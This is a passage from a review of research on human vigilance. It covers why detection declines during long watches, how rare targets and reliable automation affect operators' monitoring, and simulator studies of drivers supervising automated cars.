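Caution probably causes most of the fall in detection, as Gyles and colleagues conclude from the curve-fitting studies, and lapses add to it. Sensitivity may also fall, most plausibly when a monitor has to compare rapid events with a remembered standard. This conclusion rests largely on short experiments with frequent signals (one event in five in Gyles and colleagues' study), so it is less certain for a long watch over automation that seldom fails.

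### Why the diagnosis matters

A cautious monitor can recover lost hits by reporting more doubtful events, and incentives or feedback may encourage this. The cautious monitor in the table, with a d′ of 2.58, could return to a hit rate of 85 percent with false alarms on about 6 percent of non-signals. To reach the same hit rate, the monitor whose d′ had fallen to 2.17 would give false alarms on about 13 percent. At ten non-signals a minute, the cautious monitor would give about 37 false alarms an hour and the less sensitive monitor about 77. For the less sensitive monitor, a display that makes signals easier to distinguish is a better remedy than incentives or feedback.

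Neither remedy helps much when the monitor isn't paying attention. Someone who responds to nothing 18 percent of the time will miss 18 percent of brief signals, however obvious they are. If the signal stays visible, the monitor may catch it after the lapse, but with less time left to respond. An alert or a relief operator is more suitable for lapses.

A remedy can act on more than one cause. Robison and colleagues gave 595 students a nine-minute task and told about half of them their accuracy after each of five blocks. On average, d′ fell by 0.17 per block without feedback and by 0.03 with it. Feedback therefore did more than make people less cautious. It may also have prevented lapses, and fewer lapses would look like better sensitivity in a task where people responded only to signals.

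### What an assessor must record

For each part of the watch, the assessor needs at least the number of hits, misses, false alarms and non-signals, and enough events to tell a real change from chance. With 100 non-signals in each period, a fall in the false-alarm rate from 0.05 to 0.02 means going from five false alarms to two, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 non-signals, the same fall means going from 50 to 20, which is unlikely to be chance. Similarly, with only 20 signals in each period, a fall in the hit rate from 0.85 to 0.70 is a difference of three hits, which could also be chance.

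In 1970 Swets and Kristofferson recommended using signals weak enough to keep d′ between 1 and 2, and aiming for a false-alarm rate above 2 percent. They also advised measuring hits and false alarms at several cut-offs. An assessor can do this by asking monitors how confident they are, as Parasuraman did.

To detect lapses, the assessor can vary signal strength and include some signals that no attentive person could miss. Misses on these give a rough estimate of the lapse rate. The assessor can also require an answer to every event, so that a missing answer shows when the monitor has stopped responding.

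Such procedures can change the job the assessor wants to study. Jerison objected to deliberately inducing false alarms, because their rarity might be part of what makes vigilance difficult. Having to respond to every event also gives the monitor something to do. It is safer to use a special test to diagnose why signals are missed and a realistic one, with few signals and no extra questions, to estimate the hit rate.

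For a continuous scene such as a road, d′ depends on the same arbitrary choice of time unit as the event rate. Suppose a driver detects 85 percent of hazards and makes ten false alarms in an hour. d′ is about 3.8 if the assessor treats each second as an event, but about 2.0 if each minute is an event. The assessor can still compare periods by using the same unit throughout, or use recorded clips with a fixed number of hazards and harmless events. d′ values from different road studies are comparable only if the studies counted events in the same way.

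## Explanations of the decline in attention

Growing caution and more frequent lapses describe how detection falls during a watch, but not why. *The vigilance decrement* lists about a dozen proposed causes and endorses Broadbent's view that no single one will account for everything. The cause matters to an assessor because different explanations imply different remedies. Operators need breaks if watching uses up something that only rest restores, but incentives may do more if people stop attending because nothing makes it worthwhile.

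### Arousal and habituation

In 1948, Norman Mackworth explained the decline using research on animal learning. An animal trained to respond to a signal gradually stops responding when no reward follows, and observers who are never told whether their key presses are correct might do the same. This explanation fits the evidence poorly, because more frequent signals mean more unrewarded responses, yet *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect a larger share of signals when signals come more often.

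In 1968 Jane Mackworth proposed that attention declines because people become less aroused in monotonous surroundings and because the nervous system responds less and less to a recurring event (habituation). The evidence on arousal is fairly good. *Models of sustained attention* (Esterman and Rothlein, 2019) reviews studies that used pupil size as a sign of arousal. People's pupils were smaller than usual before they reported mind wandering and larger than usual when their surroundings had distracted them, and they responded slowly in both states. Pupil size also tracked the decline over the session. In another experiment, the threat of an electric shock improved attention and made it steadier.

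Animals also show the decline in attention. Nicotine, amphetamine and caffeine each reversed it in aged rats, and caffeine reduced it in jumping spiders, whose decline follows a curve much like the human one. Daydreaming probably does not explain the decline in spiders.

Detection tends to fall more steeply when events come faster. This is hard to explain by falling arousal, because a busier display should keep people more awake. Habituation explains it easily, since more events mean more repetition. But if the brain responds less to every event, people should also lose sensitivity, and most of the recent curve-fitting studies found little or no such loss.

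### Expectancy and probability matching

James Deese suggested in 1955 that observers continually average what they have seen to predict what will come next. Someone who has seen few signals expects few, and so looks less carefully or needs more evidence before reporting one. This explains why signals at irregular times are harder to detect. It also fits a finding in *Vigilance and Target Detection* that people who practise with frequent signals detect more in a later test than people who practise with rare ones, whatever the signal rate in that test.

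A. Craig refined the idea with probability matching, which means that observers adjust how often they report a signal until their reports are about as frequent as the signals. In 1978 he analysed 30 published studies and found that observers typically started with more reports than there were signals, and that the ratio of reports to signals then fell toward one.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 events are signals, and that an observer begins with a hit rate of 85 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The observer makes 85 hits and 45 false alarms, or 130 reports for 100 signals. If the observer then becomes more cautious until the number of reports matches the number of signals, the hit rate falls by about eight percentage points, to 77 percent, even though sensitivity stays the same.

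Matching can't explain all the findings. Observers in vigilance experiments often make almost no false alarms. An observer who detects 85 percent of signals and never gives a false alarm already makes fewer reports than there are signals, so matching should raise the hit rate. Matching also doesn't explain why people stop responding to obvious signals.

### Depletion of attentional resources

Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman, William Helton and others have argued that watching is hard work and uses up a limited supply of attention. The observer has to make a decision about every event, and a continuous task leaves no time for the supply to recover. Detection should therefore fall more steeply when the decisions are harder, which several experiments have confirmed. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, lack of sleep seems to strengthen this effect.

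In *Rest is best*, Helton and Russell (2015) tried to test depletion more strictly. They had 521 students watch small ovals that flashed 50 times a minute and press a key when one appeared slightly farther from the centre than usual. After about three and a half minutes, each student spent just under two minutes on one of five activities and then returned to the ovals. They reasoned that if the task drains specific resources, rest should help most and continuing with the ovals least. Remembering letters should come second, because it needs neither spatial memory nor prolonged watching. Remembering positions and watching for a particular letter should come third and fourth, in either order.

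The results followed this pattern for both sensitivity and response speed. Helton and Russell point out that only two of the 120 possible orders fit the prediction, so a match by chance is unlikely. But a theory in which people get fed up with the ovals would also predict rest first and more ovals last. Once those two places are fixed, six orders remain, and two of them fit. The experiment is therefore much weaker evidence against such a theory than against chance.

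Other studies also provide evidence that watching is demanding. Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate a task's mental, physical and time demands and their own effort, frustration and performance. In their 2008 review *Vigilance requires hard mental work and is stressful*, Warm, Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews concluded that people rate the workload of vigilance tasks as high, and higher still when the task is more demanding. After a watch, people also report more distress, less engagement and often fatigue. Blood flow to the brain declines along with performance.

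Studies of stress hormones support the same conclusion, though less clearly. In 1971 Marianne Frankenhaeuser and colleagues found that people released more adrenaline during a monotonous watch than during a moderately stimulating activity, and that an overloading task had the same effect. The increase in adrenaline therefore shows that a dull watch is stressful, but not that it overloads people.

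These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that vigilance tasks are too easy to tire people, but they do not establish that attention declines because mental resources run out. Forcing oneself to attend to something dull also takes effort, and blood flow could decline because people are trying less.

### Mindlessness and mind wandering

Ian Robertson, Tom Manly and their colleagues took the opposite view in the late 1990s. They argued that repetition lets people respond automatically, so they don't notice the rare event that needs a different response. Their evidence came from the SART, the test with the habitual key press. People who made more errors on it also had more everyday lapses of attention, as reported by themselves or a relative. However, SART errors can also come from haste.

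In 1981, Fisk and Schneider obtained a result that fits this theory poorly. They gave people several hundred practice trials, until detecting the signal became automatic, and performance then held steady throughout the watch. It declined only on tasks that still needed deliberate attention. Automatic detection thus seems to protect a monitor from the decline, even if automatic pressing does not.

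According to mind-wandering theories, attention withdrawn from the task goes to other thoughts. People report more of these thoughts as a session continues, but their reports can't show whether the thoughts or the loss of attention came first, since someone who has already given up on a tedious task may start to daydream. Esterman and Rothlein distinguish deliberate from unintended mind wandering. In one study, deliberate mind wandering was less common when the task was hard, but unintended mind wandering was more common, so an overall count of stray thoughts could hide both changes.

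### Weakening control and opportunity cost

Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2015), in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention*, combined parts of two theories of mind wandering, one about attentional resources and the other about failures of control. On their account, the total supply of attention stays constant, but the mind wanders by default, and people need executive control, the ability to direct their own thinking, to stay on task. As control weakens, more attention goes to mind wandering. Performance should decline most on hard tasks, which leave little attention to spare. The account does not fully explain why control weakens. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports some early support for a decline in control but calls the explanation for it abstract.

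Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2013. People can attend to only a few things at once, so while they watch, they give up the chance to think about something else. They weigh this loss, not necessarily consciously, and experience it as effort. When a task goes on without reward, the alternatives look better and attention shifts to them. This theory is consistent with the high workload ratings, because a task may feel like hard work even when it depletes no mental resource.

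A sense of having no choice may also contribute to the decline. Robert Hockey proposed that people become mentally tired when demands are high and they have little control over what they do, and Scerbo and colleagues found that people watched better when they could set the pace. Peter Hancock went further and called the decline a product of experiments that force people to watch. His explanation may also apply to backup operators, whose employers require them to watch.

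Matthew, Boominathan and colleagues (2025), in *Attention when you need*, worked out mathematically how somebody should spend attention if it has a price. At each moment their simulated observer chooses an amount of attention, *a*. The resulting observation is correct with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*)),

so an observer who pays no attention learns no more than from tossing a coin. The cost is *c*₁*a*^*c*₂, where *c*₁ sets the general price and *c*₂ sets how steeply the price rises for closer attention. The observer gains by reporting a signal while it is present and loses by reporting one that is not.

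The best strategy always varied attention over time. When *c*₂ was below about 1.7, the observer did best to ignore the display except for thorough checks at regular intervals. When closer attention took more effort than that, it did best to start with low-effort looks and attend more closely only if they suggested a signal. An observer who spread the same average attention evenly typically earned less than half as much. Checks became more frequent when detection was worth more and when signals were shorter or came sooner.

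The model explains why attention fluctuates but not why it declines, because the cost *c*₁ stays constant. Matthew and colleagues suggest adding fatigue as a gradual rise in *c*₁. But a growing desire to do something else could raise *c*₁ in the same way, so a good fit would not show whether fatigue or this desire causes the decline.

### Evidence against simple depletion

Depletion theorists usually describe attention as hard to replenish during a task, yet people can recover quickly. After less than two minutes of rest, the students Helton and Russell tested had regained their lost sensitivity, although they still responded more slowly than at the start. Ariga and Lleras reported in 2011 that brief, rare switches to another task prevented the decline, but Helton and Russell found no such benefit in a 2012 study. The supply of attention may drain and refill within minutes, but nobody has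 measured it separately from performance, so theorists can adjust the theory to fit almost any recovery time. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) describes resource depletion as the most popular explanation but at best a qualitative and vague one.

Esterman and Rothlein note that easier tasks sometimes produce larger declines in attention than harder ones, and other researchers have improved performance by making a task more varied or engaging. Luna and colleagues found a pronounced decline at low and high mental load but none at moderate load. This pattern would reconcile much of the evidence if it were reliable, but a later study did not reproduce it.

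Depletion theories also have trouble explaining the kind of failure observed, since one would expect depletion to lower sensitivity. *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task* allowed for a loss of sensitivity but, like most of the curve-fitting studies, attributed the decline to caution, lapses, and a change in how people guessed. A depletion theorist could reply that exhaustion causes the lapses.

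Findings on motivation most directly challenge the idea that attention declines because mental resources run out. In work that Esterman and Rothlein describe, the prospect of a reward that stayed in view throughout the task eliminated the decline. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, summarise two newer studies in which greater motivation and interest reduced both the decline and the growth of mind wandering. An incentive should not be able to restore depleted resources. Yet in a study by Reteig and colleagues, a reward introduced after a long period of work improved performance only briefly. One proposal is that the brain has a small energy reserve, which it uses only when the task seems worth it. There is still little evidence that such a reserve plays a causal role in the decline.

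Robison and colleagues designed their feedback experiments around this dispute. If attention is a supply that runs down, they argued, feedback may raise scores by persuading people to use more of it, but scores should still fall at the same rate. In their first experiment, feedback slowed the decline. An early improvement among the people who received it accounted for only part of the difference.

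A second experiment doubled the task to 18 minutes and tested 99 students. Sensitivity fell in both groups, but the average fall, measured in standard deviations of the individual changes, was 1.09 without feedback and 0.40 with it. A third experiment, with 281 students at another university, found no benefit from feedback. Those students performed better than the earlier ones, so they may have had less to gain, and their motivation dropped during the task whether or not they received feedback. Two of the three results count against strict depletion, but this evidence is not decisive.

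It is hard to defend the view that attention declines in these short tasks mainly because a fixed supply drains regardless of motivation. Motivation can clearly slow the decline, but whether it can do so for hours is much less certain, because the tests that best separate the theories last minutes and present signals frequently.

### The argument that perfect vigilance is impossible

*The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe and Tyndall, 2025) argues that no one can maintain complete, uninterrupted awareness of the environment, and that safety-critical systems should therefore not rely mainly on human monitoring.

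Their first premise is that attention pulses several times a second, so perception is slightly better at some moments than at others. The second is that the brain regions active in daydreaming compete with those used for the task but also support memory and creative thought, so some daydreaming is useful. The third is that nerve cells and the chemical systems that regulate attention need to recover after sustained activity.

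Sharpe and Tyndall's next premise is that even well-rested people have more lapses and microsleeps the longer they work. Another is that working memory holds little information, and only briefly, and that people must refresh their goal from time to time, which takes them off the task for a moment. Sharpe and Tyndall add Kurzban's argument that the mind keeps comparing the task with its alternatives. They reply to apparent exceptions, such as elite soldiers, experienced meditators and people who take the stimulant modafinil, that these people manage their attention better but it still fluctuates.

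The conclusion is almost certainly true, but it is of little use to an assessor, who needs to know how often a monitor will fail. No alarm or automatic detector is perfect either. Continual fluctuation sets no particular failure rate, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that a monitor is inattentive for *g* seconds in every *T* seconds, and notices any signal that is visible for at least part of the attentive time. A signal that lasts *s* seconds and starts at a random moment goes unnoticed with probability

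(*g* − *s*) / *T*,

or never, if *s* is at least as long as *g*.

Sharpe and Tyndall's premises group rapid pulses of attention with microsleeps, but the two affect monitoring differently. A monitor who is inattentive for a tenth of a second in every second will not miss a half-second signal. One who is inattentive for 20 seconds in every 200 is inattentive for the same share of the time, but will miss nearly 10 percent of half-second signals and 5 percent of ten-second signals. Rapid pulses of attention are therefore almost irrelevant to most backup jobs, while a microsleep of several seconds could be fatal.

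The premises also give little support to the claim that performance must decline rapidly regardless of expertise or motivation. Esterman and Rothlein report that moment-to-moment fluctuations are largely independent of the decline over a session, so evidence of one is not evidence of the other. The opportunity-cost premise even counts against the claim, because a monitor with more to gain should drift less. In Adams's three-hour experiment, almost nobody missed a signal that stayed on the screen for 20 seconds, so imperfect attention was good enough for that task.

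### What each explanation recommends

Under several explanations, the same remedy should work, so its success can't show which of them is right. A break, for instance, should help whether people are depleted, habituated or merely bored with the task. Predictions differ more for incentives and for easier work. Under strict depletion theory, incentives should raise performance without slowing its decline. Making the job easier should help a depleted monitor but could make a bored one perform worse.

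| Explanation | Remedy it predicts | Why the remedy should work |
|---|---|---|
| Falling arousal | Stimulants, sleep before the watch, less monotonous surroundings | They keep the monitor awake and reactive |
| Habituation | Fewer or more varied events, interruptions | The brain responds more strongly to events that are less repetitive |
| Expectancy and probability matching | Extra test signals, practice with frequent signals | The monitor expects more signals and reports doubtful ones more readily |
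| Depletion of resources | Complete rest, easier decisions | The supply recovers, or drains more slowly |
| Mindlessness and mind wandering | A more varied or engaging task | The monitor has less reason to respond automatically or daydream |
| Weakening executive control | Reminders of the goal, prompts when attention drifts | They do some of the work of bringing attention back |
| Opportunity cost | Rewards, interesting work, fewer tempting alternatives | Watching becomes more worthwhile than the alternatives |

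## How rare failures and reliable automation affect detection

Observers in Mackworth's Clock Test had 24 signals an hour to detect, while a backup operator for good automation may work for months without one. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites Parasuraman's 1986 observation that instruments now do much of the detecting people once did, but that the old problems of vigilance return when the instruments malfunction. By then the operator has seldom seen a failure and has had a long time to learn to trust the automation. Psychologists have studied the effect of rarity mainly in visual search tasks, and the effect of trust mainly in simulated flying and air traffic control.

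### Searching for rare targets

In a visual search, a person looks through a picture for a target, such as a knife in an X-ray of a bag, and reports whether it is there. Prevalence is the share of pictures that contain a target. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner gave people an artificial baggage-screening task and lowered the prevalence from 50 percent to 1 percent. The miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Other researchers got similar results when people looked for a letter T among Ls. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of targets when prevalence is 10 percent or less.

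Radiologists and airport security officers also miss more targets when targets are rare, so professional experience does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites two studies in which drivers were less likely to notice road hazards that had become rare.

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* emphasises that signals in most vigilance experiments are brief, whereas the picture in a screening task stays visible until the searcher moves on. People miss rare targets in screening tasks even though they can search for as long as they want. If faults are rare enough, an operator may likewise overlook one that stays on a control-room display.

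Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways of reducing the effect, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Inserting bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, was the only one that raised detection of rare targets, but it also produced more false alarms.

### Why people miss rare targets

One explanation is that people stop looking too soon. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*, note that people report "no target" faster when targets are rare. Someone who has found nothing in the last hundred pictures has little reason to search the next one thoroughly.

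People may also press the "no target" key out of habit, even when they have seen the target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* accepts this explanation for some circumstances. If habit were the whole explanation, people would catch nearly all their errors when allowed to correct their last answer, but how much this helps depends on how hard the search is.

The evidence for a stricter response criterion is better. In *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, people were slightly less sensitive at low prevalence, but their criterion shifted far more. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* describes an account in which people who expect few targets begin each judgement leaning towards "nothing there", so they need more evidence to decide that a target is present.

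Early quitting seems to matter less when the display keeps changing, as it does for most backup operators. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes the misses in such displays to people needing an object to stand out more as a possible target before they respond to it, which is close to having a stricter criterion.

Lapses probably contribute too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets at a prevalence of either 10 or 50 percent and concluded that mind wandering causes most of the misses. Caution and lapses also explain most of the vigilance decrement, so rare signals may worsen the same problems that appear during a long watch.

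### Automation with constant reliability

The best-known experiments on trust in automation used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people keep a symbol centred with a joystick, manage the fuel supply, and catch any instrument malfunctions that the automation monitoring the instruments missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant group detected far fewer of the automation's failures than those in the alternating group.

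*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment of this design. Twenty-four participants watched four meters with constantly moving pointers. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. When the automation detected one, a red light came on and the fault disappeared within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to notice the shifted pointer. The automation caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions at high reliability and nine at low reliability, leaving two and seven, respectively, for the participant to detect.

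Detection in the variable group rose above 80 percent after the fourth of 12 blocks, while detection in the constant group stayed low. Both groups had detected malfunctions well when they did the whole job by hand. The two groups did equally well on the joystick and fuel tasks, so the variable group had not detected more malfunctions simply by putting less effort into those tasks.

In the last two blocks, the automation stopped detecting anything. People in the constant group then improved, but never caught up. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that they had decided early how good the automation was and had stopped questioning it.

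People whose automation caught a constant 56 percent of malfunctions did no better than people whose automation caught a constant 88 percent. If people had adjusted their checking to the automation's record, the group with the less reliable automation should have been much more watchful. However, the subgroups were small, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

These results apply to people who are doing other tasks while they monitor the automation. When Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh removed the joystick and fuel tasks, people detected the failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or variable. A Level 2 driver with no other task has this advantage for a while, but loses it when they pick up a phone.

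### A single failure

Even the reliable automation in the 1992 experiment failed 12 times an hour. Molloy and Parasuraman noted in 1996 that experiments usually present several failures in one session, whereas real automation may fail once. The first failure warns people about the next. Merlo and colleagues found in 2000 that people detect failures better after the first one, so an average over many failures overstates how often people catch the first.

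Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, studied simulated air traffic control in which automation detected and resolved all but one of the conflicts between aircraft. The instructions led participants, who had seen no earlier failures, to expect high or low reliability at the time of the failure. They detected the failure better when they expected low reliability.

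Trust in the automation also rose with time on task until the failure occurred. The automation made the work feel easier, but people felt less engaged and did not use the spare capacity to do better on the remaining manual tasks. An accurate warning about when automation is likely to fail can therefore help, but a general reminder to stay alert may be less effective after hours of faultless operation.

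### Higher degrees of automation

In a hospital, for example, automation might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or give the treatment through an infusion pump. Researchers say the degree of automation is higher when automation takes over later steps in this sequence or does more of any one step. The "lumberjack" hypothesis, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder, predicts that a higher degree of automation improves results in normal operation and worsens them when the automation fails.

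Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues tested the hypothesis in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then calculated the rank correlation between the degree of automation and each outcome, on a scale from −1 to 1.

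| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

The correlations show the direction of the trade-off and how consistent it was, but not how many more failures people mishandled. For six experiments in which the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, the correlation with manual performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This suggests that people should keep making some of the decisions, but the evidence is much weaker than it looks because only two of the six experiments measured that performance, according to their individual results.

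Most participants in this research were students, but Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. The crews' situation awareness improved with more automation, and the predicted effects on workload and failure handling did not appear.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, made a good case that this was a poor test. The automation, a computerised system that helped crews follow procedures, kept working. The failure was a stuck valve in the plant, which one would expect a working aid to help a crew deal with. The original researchers measured awareness by asking which plant readings were important, which a crew could know without knowing the readings themselves. The study had few crews and no measure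 of routine performance. The operators also reported feeling more out of touch at higher degrees of automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusions in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They have also argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so laboratory trends would be a poor guide to them no matter how many experiments were combined. In 2024 they added that many real failures begin outside the automation, for example when a faulty sensor sends it false data.

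Results from another complex control task also favour automation. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. found that the highest level of automation gave the lowest workload, even during disruption, and the most consistent performance. However, disruption to the work differs from a failure of the automation, as with the stuck valve.

The trade-off is fairly well established for novices on simplified tasks. Researchers don't yet know whether it holds for experienced crews, because they have hardly ever tested such crews with automation that itself fails.

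### How much of Bainbridge's argument has been tested

Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with a monitoring job they do badly and erodes the skills they need to take over. She also warned that the operators of her day were still relying on skills they had learned while controlling plants by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

The experiments with constant reliability support her claim about monitoring, at least for people who also have other tasks to do. The 2014 meta-analysis moderately supports the claim that people perform worse when they take over from more capable automation.

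Short experiments are a weak test of skill loss. In another experiment in the 1992 report, 24 young adults performed three tasks by hand for ten minutes, then with one task automated for ten minutes, then by hand again. They did no worse after the automated period than before it. But ten minutes is too short to forget how to use a joystick, so the result doesn't test Bainbridge's concern about months of disuse. Testing her prediction about later generations would require comparing operators who learned the job by hand with operators who never did.

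### Complacency and the vigilance decrement

Automation complacency depends on how reliable the automation has been, or seems to be, while the vigilance decrement depends on time on watch. They are easy to confuse because both can worsen detection as a session goes on. In the 1993 experiments, the harmful effect of constant reliability on detection became clear after about 20 minutes, when much of the usual vigilance decrement has also occurred.

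The 1992 experiment shows complacency without a vigilance decrement. All participants watched for the same length of time, but detection rose in the variable group, so time on watch cannot explain why the constant group did so badly. The constant group's detection also stayed low throughout the automated blocks instead of starting high and declining. In the Clock Test, observers had no automation to rely on but still missed more signals after the first half hour, which is a vigilance decrement without complacency.

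In a real job, declining attention and growing trust in the automation are likely to develop together, since every uneventful hour lengthens both the watch and the automation's record of working reliably. A break may restore the operator's attention, but it provides no new reason to doubt the automation.

### Whether it is reasonable to check less often

Checking a reliable system less often may be a sensible use of time. "Complacency" implies that operators check too little, but a missed failure alone does not prove this, because even someone who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs.

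*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how often operators in a simulated flight ought to look at each task. The best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. Applied to existing data, the model indicated that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently, but that they became more efficient over time. Growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

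The same objection applies to the response criterion. For an observer who weighs costs correctly, the best criterion in signal detection theory is

c = (1 / d′) × ln[((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*C*FA / *C*miss)],

where *p* is the share of events that are signals, and *C*FA and *C*miss are the costs of a false alarm and a miss. As *p* falls, c rises, and the observer should report fewer doubtful events. The following hit rates are for an invented observer with a d′ of 2.5:

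| Share of events that are signals | Best hit rate if a miss costs as much as a false alarm | Best hit rate if a miss costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 64% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 28% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 63% |

An observer who only wants to be right as often as possible should therefore miss most rare signals. If misses have very serious consequences, the observer should report many more doubtful events and accept the false alarms. With one signal in 1,000 events, the more careful observer in the table would give about 24 false alarms for every hit.

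A similar calculation shows when checking is worthwhile. Suppose the automation fails *r* times an hour, and each failure causes a loss *L* unless the operator notices it within *s* hours. If checks are at least *s* hours apart, each one catches any failure that began in the last *s* hours, so it prevents an average loss of *rLs*. A check is worthwhile if that loss outweighs the effort of checking.

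If the automation fails once in 10,000 hours, and the operator has ten seconds to catch the failure and prevent a $10 million loss, each check is worth about $2.80. Checking every ten seconds would be worth $1,000 an hour. An occasional glance is a bad compromise here, since a check every ten minutes would catch only one failure in 60. If the automation failed once in ten million hours, checking every ten seconds would be worth only $1 an hour, and it would be reasonable to give the operator something else to do.

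The objection is therefore right that less checking can be reasonable, but that does not excuse an operator who stops watching when a miss could kill somebody. The operator does all the checking, while passengers or bystanders may suffer most of the harm from a miss, so the amount of checking that suits the operator may be far too little for everyone else. Rewards can narrow this gap only partly. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards improved the detection of rare targets, but prevalence still had a stronger effect than reward.

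### Failures once in thousands of hours

A system that fails once in 5,000 hours fails 60,000 times less often than the reliable automation in the 1992 experiment. An operator who checks it once a minute makes 300,000 checks for every failure. Targets were far more frequent than this even in the rarest condition of Wolfe's baggage task, where one picture in 100 contained a target, and in cancer screening, where radiologists find three or four cancers per 1,000 women.

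No experiment supports a particular hit rate for failures this rare. Extending the trend observed between 50 percent and 1 percent prevalence would require assuming either that misses keep rising or that they level off, and the available data are not enough to tell which is right. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) came closer to real work than most by having people watch simulated aircraft displays for one failure over three sessions, but those sessions covered only a tiny fraction of 5,000 hours.

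Operators in the field have some advantages over experimental participants. They have more to lose, and they may learn which conditions make the automation unreliable, as Bowden and colleagues suggest. A real failure may also be much more obvious than a shifted pointer on a dial. But experimental participants usually suspect that something will go wrong within the hour. The hit rate from a session with many failures therefore probably overestimates how often operators would detect an equally subtle failure after months of normal operation.

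A first failure that comes without warning is a better test, but it requires many participants because each person can be surprised only once. If 25 of 50 people notice the failure, the true rate could plausibly be between about 36 and 64 percent, and that range applies only to people in their first hours with the system. For a failure expected once in thousands of hours, an assessor should also calculate what happens if the operator almost never notices it.

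## Whether the decline appears on the road and at work

Most participants in vigilance experiments watch simple displays for signals that mean nothing to them. Drivers, baggage screeners and lifeguards watch richer scenes and have better reasons to keep watching. Researchers have tested all three groups, often in simulators, and detection declined over time in some studies but not others.

### Hazards in a driving simulator

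Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton adapted the classic vigilance task to driving in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018). Participants spent 40 minutes in a simulated self-driving car, watching for hazards on the road. As the drive went on, they detected far fewer hazards and responded more slowly to those they did detect. They also found the task demanding and stressful.

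The researchers then gave a similar task to 60 licensed drivers, mostly young students. The car travelled at 60 miles an hour through fog on a straight rural road, passing vehicles that had stopped at intersections. A vehicle was a hazard if its front end stuck about 38 centimetres into the driver's lane. The automation could not detect these hazards. Drivers responded to them by pressing a button on the steering wheel and never had to brake or steer. Half the drivers passed a vehicle every two seconds, with 64 hazards among 1,200 vehicles in a drive, and the other half passed one every four seconds, with 32 hazards among 600 vehicles.

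Rice University reported that accuracy fell by between 7 and 21 percent over the 40 minutes. In the first ten minutes, it was about 88 percent at best. Most of the drop came between the first and second ten-minute periods, much as in Teichner's curves. Drivers detected more hazards when vehicles came slowly, and when they alternated strictly between left and right. The decline looked steepest in the hardest condition, but each condition had only 15 drivers, so this could have been chance.

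The results probably look worse than they would on a road, because each vehicle was visible for only a third of a second and vanished while still about 45 metres ahead. A real vehicle emerging from the same fog would have stayed in view for about two seconds before the car reached it. Some of the misses would therefore have been late detections, although a driver who notices a hazard with one second left may still hit it.

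The practice drive also matters, because one vehicle in ten was a hazard there, compared with about one in 19 in the main drive. Drivers probably expected too many hazards at first and became more cautious about reporting them as they learned the true rate. False alarms fell along with hits, as expected under this explanation. The researchers also found a small loss of sensitivity, which they argued could not come from the practice drive, but lapses could have produced it.

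Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024), in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*, compared people who supervised the automation with people who drove manually. Detection fell in both groups, but only the supervising drivers lost sensitivity and became more prone to false alarms. False alarms had stayed level in the 2018 experiment and fallen in the 60-driver one. In all three experiments, people detected fewer hazards as an automated drive went on, but the results do not consistently explain why.

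Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the road*, adapted the task and got a very different result, with no sign of a steep decline. Twenty-eight people drove for an hour by hand and an hour with automation on a dark road, passing a parked car every four to six seconds. Between 12 and 15 percent of the cars stuck out into the lane, so there were about 100 hazards an hour. Each car stayed in view for 3.5 seconds, roughly ten times as long as in Greenlee's experiment. Accuracy was about 99 percent in both modes, but if that figure includes safe cars that drivers correctly ignored, they could have missed up to a tenth of the hazards.

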